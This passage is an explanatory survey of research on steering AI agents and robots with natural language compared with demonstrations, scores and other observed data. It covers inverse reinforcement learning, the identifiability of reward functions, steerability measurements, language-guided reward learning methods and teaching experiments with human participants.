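# Controlling AI agents with natural language instead of observations, and what human intentions language can convey

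## The claim that words control agents better than observations

An AI agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. People can change what it does by giving it data to learn from, such as examples of the behaviour they want, records of past events or scores for its actions. They can also tell it in ordinary language what they want and how the world works. Some researchers argue that language gives people better control, and that data are a poor medium for conveying complex, abstract intentions.

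Suppose the owner of a household robot has polished the floors and now wants the robot to carry things more carefully. The owner could let it skid across the hall a few dozen times, with and without cups, and train it on the recordings, or could tell it that the floor is slippery. *Language-Guided World Models* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a slippery floor to argue for telling it, because that one fact could make the robot more careful with every object in the room without it having to break anything first. But the sentence doesn't name an action or make a request, so whether the robot slows down depends on how it was built.

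### Policies, rewards, world models and observed data

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. Researchers write it π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a when the world is in state s. A *reward function* scores outcomes or actions by how much somebody wants them, so a delivered cup might earn +1 and a broken one −5. A *world model* is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen after each action. Zhang and colleagues start from a version that takes a state and an action and returns probabilities for the next state, the reward, and whether the task has ended. An agent can use its world model to practice in simulation and improve its policy there. Agents without one have to learn from data collected in the real environment.

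The information that the floor is slippery should make the world model predict more dropped cups after fast turns. The policy changes only because the reward function penalizes dropped cups. If the reward depended only on delivery speed, the same information might lead the robot to skid on purpose.

*Observations* here are data recorded from behaviour or from an environment, as opposed to statements about them. (Roboticists also use the word for a single camera image.) There are four main kinds. A *demonstration* is an example of the wanted behaviour, such as the owner carrying a tray slowly across the hall while the robot records it. Recorded transitions are logs of what happened and what followed, such as the robot turning at a certain speed and a wheel slipping. A numerical score is a person's or program's rating of a stretch of behaviour, and a comparison is a judgement that one stretch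 was better than another. People often give scores and comparisons on purpose, which makes them a little like speech, but each is about particular episodes rather than a general rule.

In imitation learning, an agent copies demonstrations directly. In inverse reinforcement learning, it uses the demonstrations to infer the reward function that the demonstrator seems to be pursuing. In plain reinforcement learning, it learns from rewards by trial and error.

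How much an agent can learn from a person's actions depends partly on whether the person is demonstrating a task or merely being recorded doing it. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) compared people who moved across a board of tiles simply to do a task with people who did it to teach somebody else. The teachers visited a greater variety of safe tiles and returned to earlier positions far more often, 1.38 times on average against 0.10 for the others. Because a person who demonstrates is already trying to communicate, an argument about what recordings fail to convey does not automatically apply to demonstrations.

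### The claim and its four parts

Zhang and colleagues criticize world models that people can adjust only with observed data. They call observations "inadequate for conveying complex, abstract human intentions", and collecting them requires real actions in the environment, which can be expensive, slow and risky. An *intention* is what a person wants an agent to do or bring about, including the reasons for the request and its limits. An *abstraction* is a category or rule that covers many particular cases, such as "fragile objects".

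They cite two works for the view that observations are poorly suited to this purpose. Zheng, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Progressively Efficient Learning*, start from much the same premise, that imitation learning and reinforcement learning support only "low-level, inefficient forms of communication". This is weak independent support, because Khanh Nguyen is joint first author of both that paper and the one citing it. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Show or tell?*, found experimentally that human teachers conveyed complicated rules to human learners better in words than by demonstration.

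In an earlier paper, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training a reward function from a user's feedback, and suggested conditioning that function on natural-language instructions. The same agent could then pursue many goals, and the user could select one by naming it through a separate channel, which should be harder to forge than instructions arriving through the agent's sensors. The researchers also expected language to generalise in ways that people could predict more easily. In their example, asking for coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making it at eight for several days while a machine watches.

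In the coffee case, a machine that had watched for four mornings could not tell whether the owner wants coffee at eight or on waking, or whether weekends count. The spoken request specifies both, but it does not cover mornings when the owner is away. The request is therefore also *underspecified*, meaning that it fits several different intentions, though fewer than the observations do.

The claim that words control agents better than observations combines four statements:

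1. Observations fit more than one intention, so an agent that learns from them may act on the wrong one.
2. Words can state an abstraction outright, where data can only supply instances of it.
3. Agents can interpret those words as the speaker means them.
4. Conveying an intention more accurately gives the speaker better control over the agent.

The claim that observations are "inadequate" is ambiguous. It might mean that no amount of data would be enough, or only that the necessary amount is impractical to collect. Leike and colleagues grant that with unlimited feedback from the right range of situations, and a large enough model, an agent could learn the correct reward function. In the extreme case, it could keep a table with an entry for every situation. So for scores, at least, the problem is collecting enough of them from the right range of situations. Demonstrations are more limited,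 because different reward functions can produce identical behaviour however much of it the agent sees.

Words can convey abstractions only if speaker and listener share them. A robot with no concept of fragility can't act on the word "fragile". *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024) notes that natural language can express more than the formal languages engineers used to write goals for planning software, but is also more ambiguous and less precise.

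Whether agents can interpret words depends on the particular machine, and the answer has changed with the technology. In 2018, nobody had built an agent that could. Leike and colleagues wrote that language would make feedback more efficient if a system could learn to translate utterances into the format that reward training needs. They also noted a circularity, since the system would have to learn from feedback how to interpret feedback. Even in 2024, Zhang and colleagues had to design a special architecture to get their world model to use short written descriptions reliably in a simple grid game.

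The step from conveying an intention to controlling the agent is the easiest to overlook. A robot might correctly detect that its owner wants it to be careful and still rush, because its policy responds to something else.

The slippery-floor example also confuses the benefit of language with the benefit of a shared world model. Suppose the robot has m tasks, each with its own policy. Without a world model, somebody has to collect fresh data on the polished floor for each task. With a shared world model, one batch of data is enough, since the agent can then rework every policy in simulation. The owner would get this reduction from m batches to one even without language, by recording slips. Language removes only the one remaining batch. That is still useful when the batch consists of accidents, but it is a smaller advantage than it first appears.

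### Goals, facts and limits

An owner can use language to give a robot a goal ("Bring the tea"), a fact about the world ("The floor is slippery"), or a limit on how it may pursue its goals ("Never carry boiling water past the children"). Nguyen (2022), in *Enriching Communication Between Humans and AI Agents*, draws part of this distinction when he asks that agents both infer intentions and extract knowledge from what people say. Utterances also differ in form. An *instruction* specifies which action to take or which task to do, while a *description* states what is valuable or how the world works and leaves the choice of action to the agent.

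Observations convey some of these better than others. They are often excellent for conveying facts. A log of wheel slips measures the friction of the hall floor far more exactly than the word "slippery" does, and the owner may not know the friction. Goals are harder to convey through observations, as the coffee example shows.

Limits are probably the hardest intentions to learn from observation, because there is usually nothing to see when someone keeps to one. A robot watching an owner who never carries boiling water past the children sees only uneventful trips, and cannot tell which of the things that did not happen were forbidden. Scores help only if the event occurs and somebody gives it a low score, or if somebody thinks to describe it in advance. Leike and colleagues wanted users to be able to warn an agent about bad outcomes before they occurred, and thought language was a more feasible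 way to do this than generating videos of imaginary accidents.

They also argued for treating a limit as a constraint rather than a very low reward. An agent that loses points for a forbidden act may still commit it if larger rewards follow, whereas a constraint blocks the act outright. But the person setting the constraint has to know which acts lead to disaster, and stating it in words does not give them that knowledge.

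### What counts as control

ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) defines controllability as the property that allows a person or other external agent to intervene in a system's functioning. The system must be able to show its state to the controller, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions. This is a sensible minimum for an off switch, but it does not help much in comparing two ways of steering the same robot, because both might meet it.

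For that purpose, controllability has to be a matter of degree. It is how reliably a person can bring about a chosen change in an agent's behaviour, with reasonable effort and without unwanted changes. Its four components are reach, precision, effort and side effects. In the robot example, reach is whether telling the robot about the floor makes it slow down in every room where it should. Precision is whether it slows down by the right amount instead of stopping in the doorway. Effort is how many attempts the owner needs. Side effects are unwanted changes, such as the robot also slowing down on dry carpet.

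Researchers have measured all four, mostly for models that generate text or images. In *GenCtrl*, Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) take their definition of reach from control theory. An outcome is reachable from a starting point if some sequence of inputs leads to it, and a system is fully controllable over a set of outcomes if every outcome in the set is reachable from every starting point. In practice, they accept outcomes that are reachable from most starting points.

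Precision and side effects need to be measured separately because a single measure of error mixes them. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) separates them by treating a text's scores as coordinates. For example, a text might score 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for formality, on scales from 0 to 1. The user asks for difficulty 0.7 and no change in formality, and the model returns a text with difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.7. The total error is the straight-line distance between the requested and actual scores, about 0.22. Difficulty rose by 0.1 less than the requested 0.4, a miscalibration of 0.25. Formality rose by 0.2, and the side effect is that unrequested change divided by the text's total movement of about 0.36, or 0.55.

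They then tested language models from 2023 to 2025 on rewriting requests generated from a template, so that rare combinations of goals counted as much as common ones. Larger models were better calibrated but still had side effects. Llama-3.3-70B had a median sideways ratio of 0.718, and when asked only to make a text harder to read, it tended to make it more formal as well. More detailed prompts did not fix this. A small model with only two attributes to manage followed verbal requests better after reinforcement learning with the error as a numerical penalty. Its average total error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, though side effects remained. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) likewise scores the wanted change separately from damage to fluency, task ability and safety.

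Words do not always give more control than examples on these measures. Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models for stories at a given level of formality. For two of the models, adding five examples to the first request widened the range of reachable outcomes more than five turns of verbal dialogue without examples did. For the third, the dialogue widened it more. All three models received the request in words, so the study compares adding examples to a verbal request with adding more dialogue. The corrections told the models the level requested and the level they had produced, but the models still overshot.

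Language may take more effort than the slippery-floor example suggests, because one sentence may not be enough. In a study by Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, people saw an image that a model had generated and wrote prompts to make the same model produce it again. The model could produce the image, so any failure lay in the steering. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. After five tries, the last image was closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, where chance would give 50%. When users instead wrote one prompt and then chose among suggested images, the improvement was more than twice as large as when they rewrote the prompt. Choosing one image over another is a comparison, which is observed data. It may matter that these users could see the target and only had to recognise which image was closer to it, whereas the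 robot's owner has no picture of "careful" to match.

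## What demonstrations leave undecided, and how words narrow it

Suppose the owner teaches the robot by carrying a mug of coffee across a table, curving around an open laptop and passing close to a person on the other side. The owner may have been avoiding the laptop, may have wanted to stay near the person who was about to take the mug, or may just like to move in curves. The robot has a complete recording of the movement, but all three explanations fit it.

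### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. It usually starts from a list of features, which are measurable properties such as the mug's tilt and its distances from the laptop and the person. Each feature has a weight, positive if the person wants more of it and negative if they want less. The reward of a trajectory τ (one movement from start to finish) is the weighted sum R(τ) = θ · φ(τ), where φ(τ) lists the feature totals and θ lists the weights. The robot has to infer these weights from the person's behaviour, since it can only measure the features.

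To do that, it needs an assumption about how people act on their rewards. A standard one comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · φ) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the probability by about 2.7. If the only two routes are around the laptop, with a reward of 3, and over it, with a reward of 1, the model assigns a probability of 88% to the person going around. The other 12% allows for imperfect demonstrations. "Maximum entropy" means that the distribution matches the average features of the demonstrations and adds no further preference for any trajectory.

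To learn the weights, the robot starts with a guess, works out which trajectories that guess makes likely, and compares their average features with those of the demonstrated trajectories. If the owner kept further from the laptop than the robot predicted, the robot raises the weight on laptop distance. It repeats this process until the averages match.

Ziebart and colleagues trained a model to infer drivers' preferences from GPS records of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as road type, speed and turns. On 7,403 trips that the model had not seen, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route. So a machine can learn preferences that nobody wrote down from recordings alone, at least well enough to predict what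 people will do next, but it is harder to learn why they do it.

### Many reward functions for one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, already pointed out that a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward function R if and only if, for every action a,

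(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the long-run value of each state for an agent that follows the policy. The inequality therefore means that the agent never gains by taking action a once and then returning to its policy. Such inequalities usually leave a region of reward functions, which always includes R = 0 because any behaviour is optimal when every reward is zero.

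Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states represent the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. But avoiding the laptop and staying near the person are different goals, because they lead to different behaviour once somebody moves the laptop. Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose any environment on a fixed set of states and actions needs only a small, logarithmic number of them to remove this kind of ambiguity. This is a strong result in favour of observations, but it assumes that the demonstrator behaves optimally and that the learner can rearrange the world at will, which few owners would allow at home.

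Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the robot sees only one environment, the remaining ambiguity is harmless under two conditions. The person must behave as the maximum-entropy model, or a closely related one, assumes, and the robot must act in the environment where it learned. Every reward function that fits the person's behavior then ranks all policies in the same order as the true one.

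The guarantee disappears if the dynamics of the environment change, even slightly. Suppose one in ten fast turns on the old floor ends in a slip. A reward function that deducts 1 point for every fast turn and one that deducts 10 points for every slip then deduct the same amount on average, so demonstrations on that floor can't distinguish them. After the owner polishes the floor, half of all fast turns end in a slip. The first function still deducts 1 point per fast turn, but the second now deducts an average of 5. A robot that learned the first when the owner meant the second may keep slipping. The owner could have resolved the ambiguity beforehand by saying "I don't mind speed, I mind slipping."

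Learning from demonstrations can also fail when the model of the person is wrong. Skalse and Abate examine a standard model of noisy choice, in which people take better actions more often. Learning with this model still recovers the correct ranking of policies if the person is more or less noisy than assumed, but not if they differ from the model in any other way. If only the best policy has to be correct, it is enough that the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one. People don't reliably do even that, because many of their mistakes are systematic.

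### Goals and mistakes

A robot could infer its owner's goals if it knew which mistakes the owner tends to make and discounted them, and it could spot the mistakes if it knew the goals, but it starts out knowing neither. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why looking for the simplest explanation that covers both doesn't solve this problem.

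They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Any reward function can be part of such a pair, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output π. For example, the owner who steers the mug around the laptop might want to ruin the laptop but be very bad at acting on that goal.

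This is absurd, but a preference for simplicity does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and by that measure some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, the person wants nothing and has a fixed habit of doing exactly what they do. In another, they plan perfectly and earn a point for whatever they do. In a third, they lose a point for whatever they do and try to score as low as possible.

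Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so a description of the behaviour is close to the minimum length. These absurd pairs are short because each adds only a few lines of code to that description. A sensible explanation has to add much more, such as the size of every bias and the situations in which it appears. In anchoring experiments, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

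Every sensible pair of a reward function and a planner also has a twin with the opposite reward function and a planner that reverses it, and the twin's program is hardly any longer. So simplicity cannot separate what a person wants from the exact opposite. This is proven for programming languages that can express operations such as negation briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue informally that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones, which they label a conjecture, but the problem with twins does not depend on it. Watching the demonstrator in more environments helps if the demonstrator is optimal, but it does not necessarily help otherwise, because a planner can go wrong in every environment.

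Inverse reinforcement learning still works in practice because its designers build in assumptions about people. The maximum-entropy formula, for example, makes better trajectories more likely, which excludes planners that aim for the worst. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*. They concern what people want or what counts as roughly rational, and they cannot be learned from observation alone. A wrong assumption hardly matters for predicting taxi routes, since a model can copy a habit whether or not the habit is a mistake, but it does matter when a robot is supposed to do better than its teacher.

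The owner can't supply the missing assumption just by telling the robot "I only bumped the table by accident", because this helps only if the robot already takes such remarks at face value. Speaking is also behaviour, so a planner that reverses actions could reverse sentences too. Armstrong and Mindermann also distrust people's judgements of their own values, because these judgements can change with the order of the questions. Words therefore don't get around the theorem, but they become useful once designers make the fairly natural assumption that what people say is connected to what they want.

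A milder version of the problem arises in ordinary robot lessons. Suppose the owner keeps the mug upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the mug to think about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give every feature an attention level βᵢ as well as a weight θᵢ:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ))

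Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the behaviour. If the product is close to zero, the demonstrations cannot show whether the weight or the attention is low. The robot therefore looks for features that vary more than usual across the demonstrations, tells the person which feature it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. After the robot named the feature, their new demonstrations improved the learned reward function by 0.021 on a normalized scale. New demonstrations without guidance made it worse by 0.018, and those that followed a display of the robot's current behaviour made it worse by 0.016. The effects are small, and the experimenters made sure that the robot always named the right feature. The learning algorithm also gave that feature extra weight when the robot had named it, so the improvement did not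 come from the sentence alone. Still, more demonstrations without guidance did not help at all. The robot's sentence directed the person's attention without stating a preference, and the person then conveyed the preference by moving the arm.

### Adding two words to the demonstration

Now suppose the owner says "stay away" while carrying the mug. The numbers below are invented. The robot starts with three equally likely hypotheses. Each likelihood is the probability of seeing that demonstration, or hearing those words, if the hypothesis is true.

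| What the owner wants | Prior | Likelihood of the demonstration | Posterior after the demonstration | Likelihood of "stay away" | Posterior after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0.5 | 0.889 |
| Stay near the person | 0.333 | 0.4 | 0.444 | 0.05 | 0.089 |
| Prefer curved paths | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.111 | 0.05 | 0.022 |

Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood and divides by the total. Since the priors are equal, the demonstration gives avoiding the laptop and staying near the person a probability of 0.4/0.9 each, and curved paths 0.1/0.9. Ten more demonstrations with everything in the same place would practically eliminate curved paths, but the other two would still be tied.

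Including the words gives products of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which sum to 0.225. Avoiding the laptop now has a probability of 0.2/0.225, or about 89%.

The demonstration settles what the robot should stay away from. The words seem to provide all the useful evidence only because the table leaves out an obvious possibility, that the owner might want the robot to stay away from the person. "Stay away" fits avoiding the person as well as it fits avoiding the laptop, so we give the words a likelihood of 0.5. From the words alone, each would have a probability of 45%. But somebody who wanted the robot to avoid the person would hardly have carried the mug right past them, so we give the demonstration a likelihood of 0.02. With both pieces of evidence, the probability is 85% for avoiding the laptop and 4% for avoiding the person.

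*QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of multiplication into robots that learn while people correct them. In one example, a driver nudges a semi-autonomous car away from some traffic cones, and the new path also runs closer to a puddle. A system that learns only from the nudge raises the weight of every feature that increased, so it may infer that the driver prefers to be near puddles.

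If the driver also says "Stay far from the cones!", a language model estimates which features the sentence concerns, how much their weights should change and how certain that reading is. Suppose the nudge increased both distance from the cones and closeness to the puddle by 1, which on its own might raise both weights by 1. Given the sentence, the system assigns the puddle weight a small prior variance, say 0.01, so that it rises by only 0.01. If the language model proposes raising the cone weight by 2, and the prior and the proposal each have a variance of 1, the cone weight rises by (1 + 2)/(1 + 1) = 1.5. A vague sentence gives the proposal a larger variance, so the nudge counts for more. In simulated driving and robot manipulation, this method reduced the error in the learned reward function by over 70% compared with learning from corrections alone or with simpler ways of combining the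 two.

### Turning an instruction into a mask

A robot rarely starts with a short list of hypotheses. If its reward function is a neural network that takes raw measurements as input, the robot might learn any accidental pattern in the demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot arm that delivers a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. Its state consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the gripper, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

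Their method gives a language model the instruction and a description of these numbers. The model returns a *mask*, a list of 19 ones and zeros that marks which numbers matter. For "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask keeps the six numbers for the positions of the gripper and the laptop and marks the other thirteen as irrelevant.

The simplest way to use the mask would be to delete the thirteen numbers. But language models make mistakes, and a network cannot learn from a number that it never receives. Hwang and colleagues therefore leave all the numbers in and train the network to ignore the irrelevant ones, by adding a penalty to the usual inverse reinforcement learning loss:

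J = L_IRL + λ · L_mask

L_mask is calculated by adding random noise to one number at a time and measuring how much the reward changes. If moving the person changes the reward from 2.0 to 2.6, the penalty is 0.6, because the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant. The same change from moving the laptop adds no penalty, because the mask marks the laptop's position as relevant. The constant λ sets how much weight the penalty has relative to fitting the demonstrations.

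"Stay close to the laptop" and "Stay away from the laptop" should produce the same mask, because a mask doesn't specify which of the two to do. The network has to learn that from the demonstrations and the instruction, which it also receives as an input.

If the owner says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. A detour around the laptop suggests "Stay away from the laptop", and the system builds its mask from this clearer instruction.

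Hwang and colleagues simulated people who cared about up to five features: distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. Each feature could be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, which gives 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where nothing matters. They scored each learned reward function by how often it picked the better of two trajectories. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than earlier language-conditioned learning and needed up to 4.7 times less data. Both methods received the instruction, but the earlier one used it only as an input. The results therefore measure the benefit of using the instruction to decide what to ignore, rather than the benefit of having an instruction at all. Deleting the masked numbers worked well when the masks were perfect and badly when a language model wrote them.

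To test vague instructions, Hwang and colleagues used six simple preferences that each involved one object. The language model's clarifications included the correct interpretation 76.4% of the time. Masks were rated by F1 score, which combines false alarms and omissions and has a maximum of 1. They scored 0.67 with vague instructions, 0.78 with clarified ones and 0.88 with clear ones. Clarification improved the score by reducing false alarms, though omissions rose slightly. For training, the researchers used the clarifications from the most accurate of five rounds, which makes the final results look slightly better than a typical round would.

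They also tested the method on a real robot arm, which two experts guided by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. With masks from a language model, the gap in reward between the system's chosen trajectories and the best available ones was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method. With perfect masks, it was 59.4% smaller. The preferences still came from a fixed set of easily named features, and a mask would not help a person whose wishes involve something outside the 19 numbers.

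### Words for the features, demonstrations for the weights

A robot may also lack a feature it needs, or have one that is too narrow. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a system that lets people change the list of features through spoken or typed corrections. After each correction, a language model can add a missing feature, generalize one that is too specific, or mask one that is irrelevant. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning then sets the features' weights from demonstrations.

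If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX might add distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to distance from electronics, and drop a feature about a bowl. The argument is that people can use language to name features that a trajectory reflects only indirectly. Once the features are right, demonstrations are a good way to learn the trade-offs between them.

The researchers first tested FLEX on a nine-by-nine grid with corrections such as "Don't burn yourself on the stove." They compared it with a method that only adds features, one that only masks features from an exhaustive list, and a language model that rewrites the whole feature list at once. A score of 1 means the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst.

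| Edits needed | FLEX | Only adds | Only masks | One-step rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalize | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mask | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalize | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and mask | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Mask and generalize | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers designed these scenarios around FLEX's own edits, so a method that lacks one of those edits was almost bound to do badly somewhere. The one-step rewrite is a fairer comparison because it could in principle make every edit. Its scores range from 0.64 on the simplest case to 0.99 on a harder one. In separate runs of 105 trials each, FLEX's language model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when generalizing and 3.8% when masking. That model was GPT-4o, and these error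 rates may well be lower with newer, more capable models.

A longer test on a simulated robot arm shows that ambiguity can mislead the person as well as the robot. The user first tells the robot to go near a bowl, mistakenly thinking it matters, and later asks it to protect the laptop and ignore the bowl. When a phone appears next to the laptop, the robot steers clear of both. This satisfies the user, but the robot's list of features contains only the laptop. The user discovers the omission when somebody takes the laptop away, and says "Don't spill on my phone too". FLEX then broadens the laptop feature to electronics. Across three such sequences, with coffee, a lit candle and a bowling ball, FLEX learned the intended reward function after one or two corrections and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

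Twelve people then typed their own corrections to teach preferences the researchers had assigned. They rated FLEX higher than the add-only method for performance (p = 0.035), understanding their intent (p = 0.006) and avoiding unintended changes (p = 0.047). Against the mask-only method, the difference was significant only for understanding their intent (p = 0.031). The participants watched a simulation because some other methods moved the arm erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

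These studies are decent evidence that words and demonstrations work better together, but they aren't very independent. QuickLAP, Masked IRL, FLEX and the robot that asks about uncertain features all come from overlapping teams at MIT, and three of the four were developed around a robot arm carrying coffee near a laptop.

Some of this narrowing comes from the language model rather than the user's words. The user mentioned a laptop and a phone but not electronics, and the model supplied that category from its general knowledge of what spilled coffee ruins. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption, and a good one for most households. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* acknowledges that such common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. An owner who doesn't mind coffee spilling on a dead phone, for example,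 would have to say so.

Words can also indicate how much a feature should matter, though not every method uses them this way. If a user says "Stay even further away from the laptop", FLEX uses the sentence to identify the laptop as relevant but doesn't use "even further", because it learns weights only from demonstrations. QuickLAP could use those words, since its language model proposes how much each weight should change. But "even further" doesn't specify a distance, and the user may find it easier to push the arm to the right place.

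## Experiments comparing teaching by showing with teaching by telling

Most of the robots in the last section learned from words and demonstrations together. Finding out which works better alone requires teaching the same thing both ways and testing the learners. Sumers and colleagues did this with people in 2023, in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues cite for their claim about observations.

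### A game with eight kinds of object

Sumers and colleagues paired people online as teacher and learner. The learner moved a figure around a screen with five objects in each corner, each worth +1 or −1 point. Both could see the objects, but only the teacher could see what they were worth. The learner had 30 seconds to study the screen and 8 seconds to collect objects, while the teacher could not collect any. Then the teacher either typed messages, which the learner could not answer, or played the same level while the learner watched.

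The objects were blue or pink, square or triangular, and solid or hollow, which makes eight kinds. A hidden rule determined which four kinds were good. After ten rounds, learners filled in a survey about the value of each kind.

The rules differed in *Boolean complexity*, which is roughly the number of times a logical formula for the rule mentions a feature. "Pink" has a complexity of 1, and "solid pink or hollow blue" has a complexity of 4. The hardest rules had a complexity of 6, such as "every triangle except the hollow blue one, plus the hollow pink square". (The same four kinds are also "solid triangles and hollow pink shapes", so a teacher who spots the pattern needs fewer words than the number suggests.)

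In the first experiment, 416 people completed all ten rounds. Learners who received messages knew more about the objects at the end than the other learners did, and their lead grew with the complexity of the rule. Showing was nearly as good as telling for the simplest rules, such as "pink", where the fitted regression implies that learners who received messages had about 1.2 times the odds of answering a survey question correctly. The implied ratio was about 2.3 for the middle rules and 3.6 for the hardest.

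Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the real one. If the teacher collected mostly triangles, for example, a learner might conclude that all triangles were good. Both kinds of teacher struggled with the hardest rules, but learners who watched demonstrations simplified even the rules of medium difficulty. The overall difference was fairly weak (p = 0.045). Some of the simplification may also have come from the teachers, who earned a bonus for the learner's points and could do reasonably well by teaching a simpler rule that was good enough.

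### When the teacher cannot see the colours

Sumers and colleagues suspected that messages worked because teachers could name colours and shapes. They ran a second experiment with 568 people, using only the two easier levels of complexity, and hid the colours, shapes and fills from some of the teachers. These teachers saw only where the good and bad objects were, while the learners saw the same screen as before.

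The teachers who typed messages now had to write things like "top left the top 2 are negative", which is little help once the next round starts with different objects in that corner. They sent more text than the teachers who could see the colours, and their learners understood less. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round. That conveys more than any demonstration could, but few people would have the patience to do that. Even with the simplest rules, learners who got these teachers' messages collected fewer points over the ten rounds than learners who watched demonstrations.

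Hiding the colours made almost no difference to demonstrations. Most demonstrators played the level well, and 75% of their replays achieved the highest possible score, which required knowing only where the good objects were. But learners from demonstrations had trouble with rules of complexity 4, whether or not their teacher could see the colours. The demonstrators rated the game as easy and their learners rated it as hard, which suggests that teaching by showing leaves most of the effort to the learner.

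Telling therefore works better than showing when the teacher and the learner share the abstractions that make up the rule, but it loses this advantage and can work worse than showing when they don't.

When a person teaches a household robot, the robot is usually the one that lacks an abstraction, such as fragility. These experiments don't cover that case, because every learner could see the colours and already knew the words for them. Demonstrations might not help such a robot either. It could copy how its owner carries one vase, but if it can't detect fragility, it can't work out which other objects need the same care.

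In an earlier game from 2020, Sumers and colleagues found no real advantage for language even when the teacher and the learner saw the same things. Objects were worth between −10 and 10 points. Circles earned points, squares lost points and triangles were worth nothing. The colour of a circle or square determined how many points it earned or lost. In one version, a pink circle was worth 8 to 10 points and a turquoise one much less. Learners had time to visit only one of four clusters of objects in each round, so they had to choose a cluster and then decide what to pick up there. The table shows the average final scores, out of a possible 186, for 164 pairs.

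| Teaching method | Teacher saw colours, shapes and values | Teacher saw only values |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

Another 111 people played alone. Those who saw only colours and shapes also averaged 59, so messages from a teacher who couldn't see the colours had no measurable benefit. Those who saw the values themselves averaged 168. When the teacher couldn't see the colours, the message group scored 41 points lower and the demonstration group scored 7 points higher, though 7 points is small compared with the differences between individual pairs.

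Sumers and colleagues then used the objects each learner picked up in the last three rounds to estimate what that learner valued, much as inverse reinforcement learning does. Learners who saw demonstrations better understood that circles are good in general. Only learners whose teacher sent messages and could see the colours gave the right weight to the most valuable combination, such as pink circles. But many of these teachers mentioned the best circles immediately and said only later, if at all, that triangles were worthless.

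Language probably did better in the 2023 game partly because a half-learned rule was less useful there. In 2020, someone who had learned only "collect circles" could still score quite well. But when the rule is "solid pink or hollow blue", half of the kinds with any single feature, such as pink, are good and half are bad, so a learner who simplifies the rule to one feature does no better than chance.

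### Networks that invent their own code

The people in these games already shared a language, so the results depend partly on English having words for pink and hollow. In *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems*, Yu, Goodman and Mu (2023) removed this advantage by training pairs of neural networks that started with no shared conventions. The networks played a game from research on how listeners interpret instructions and descriptions.

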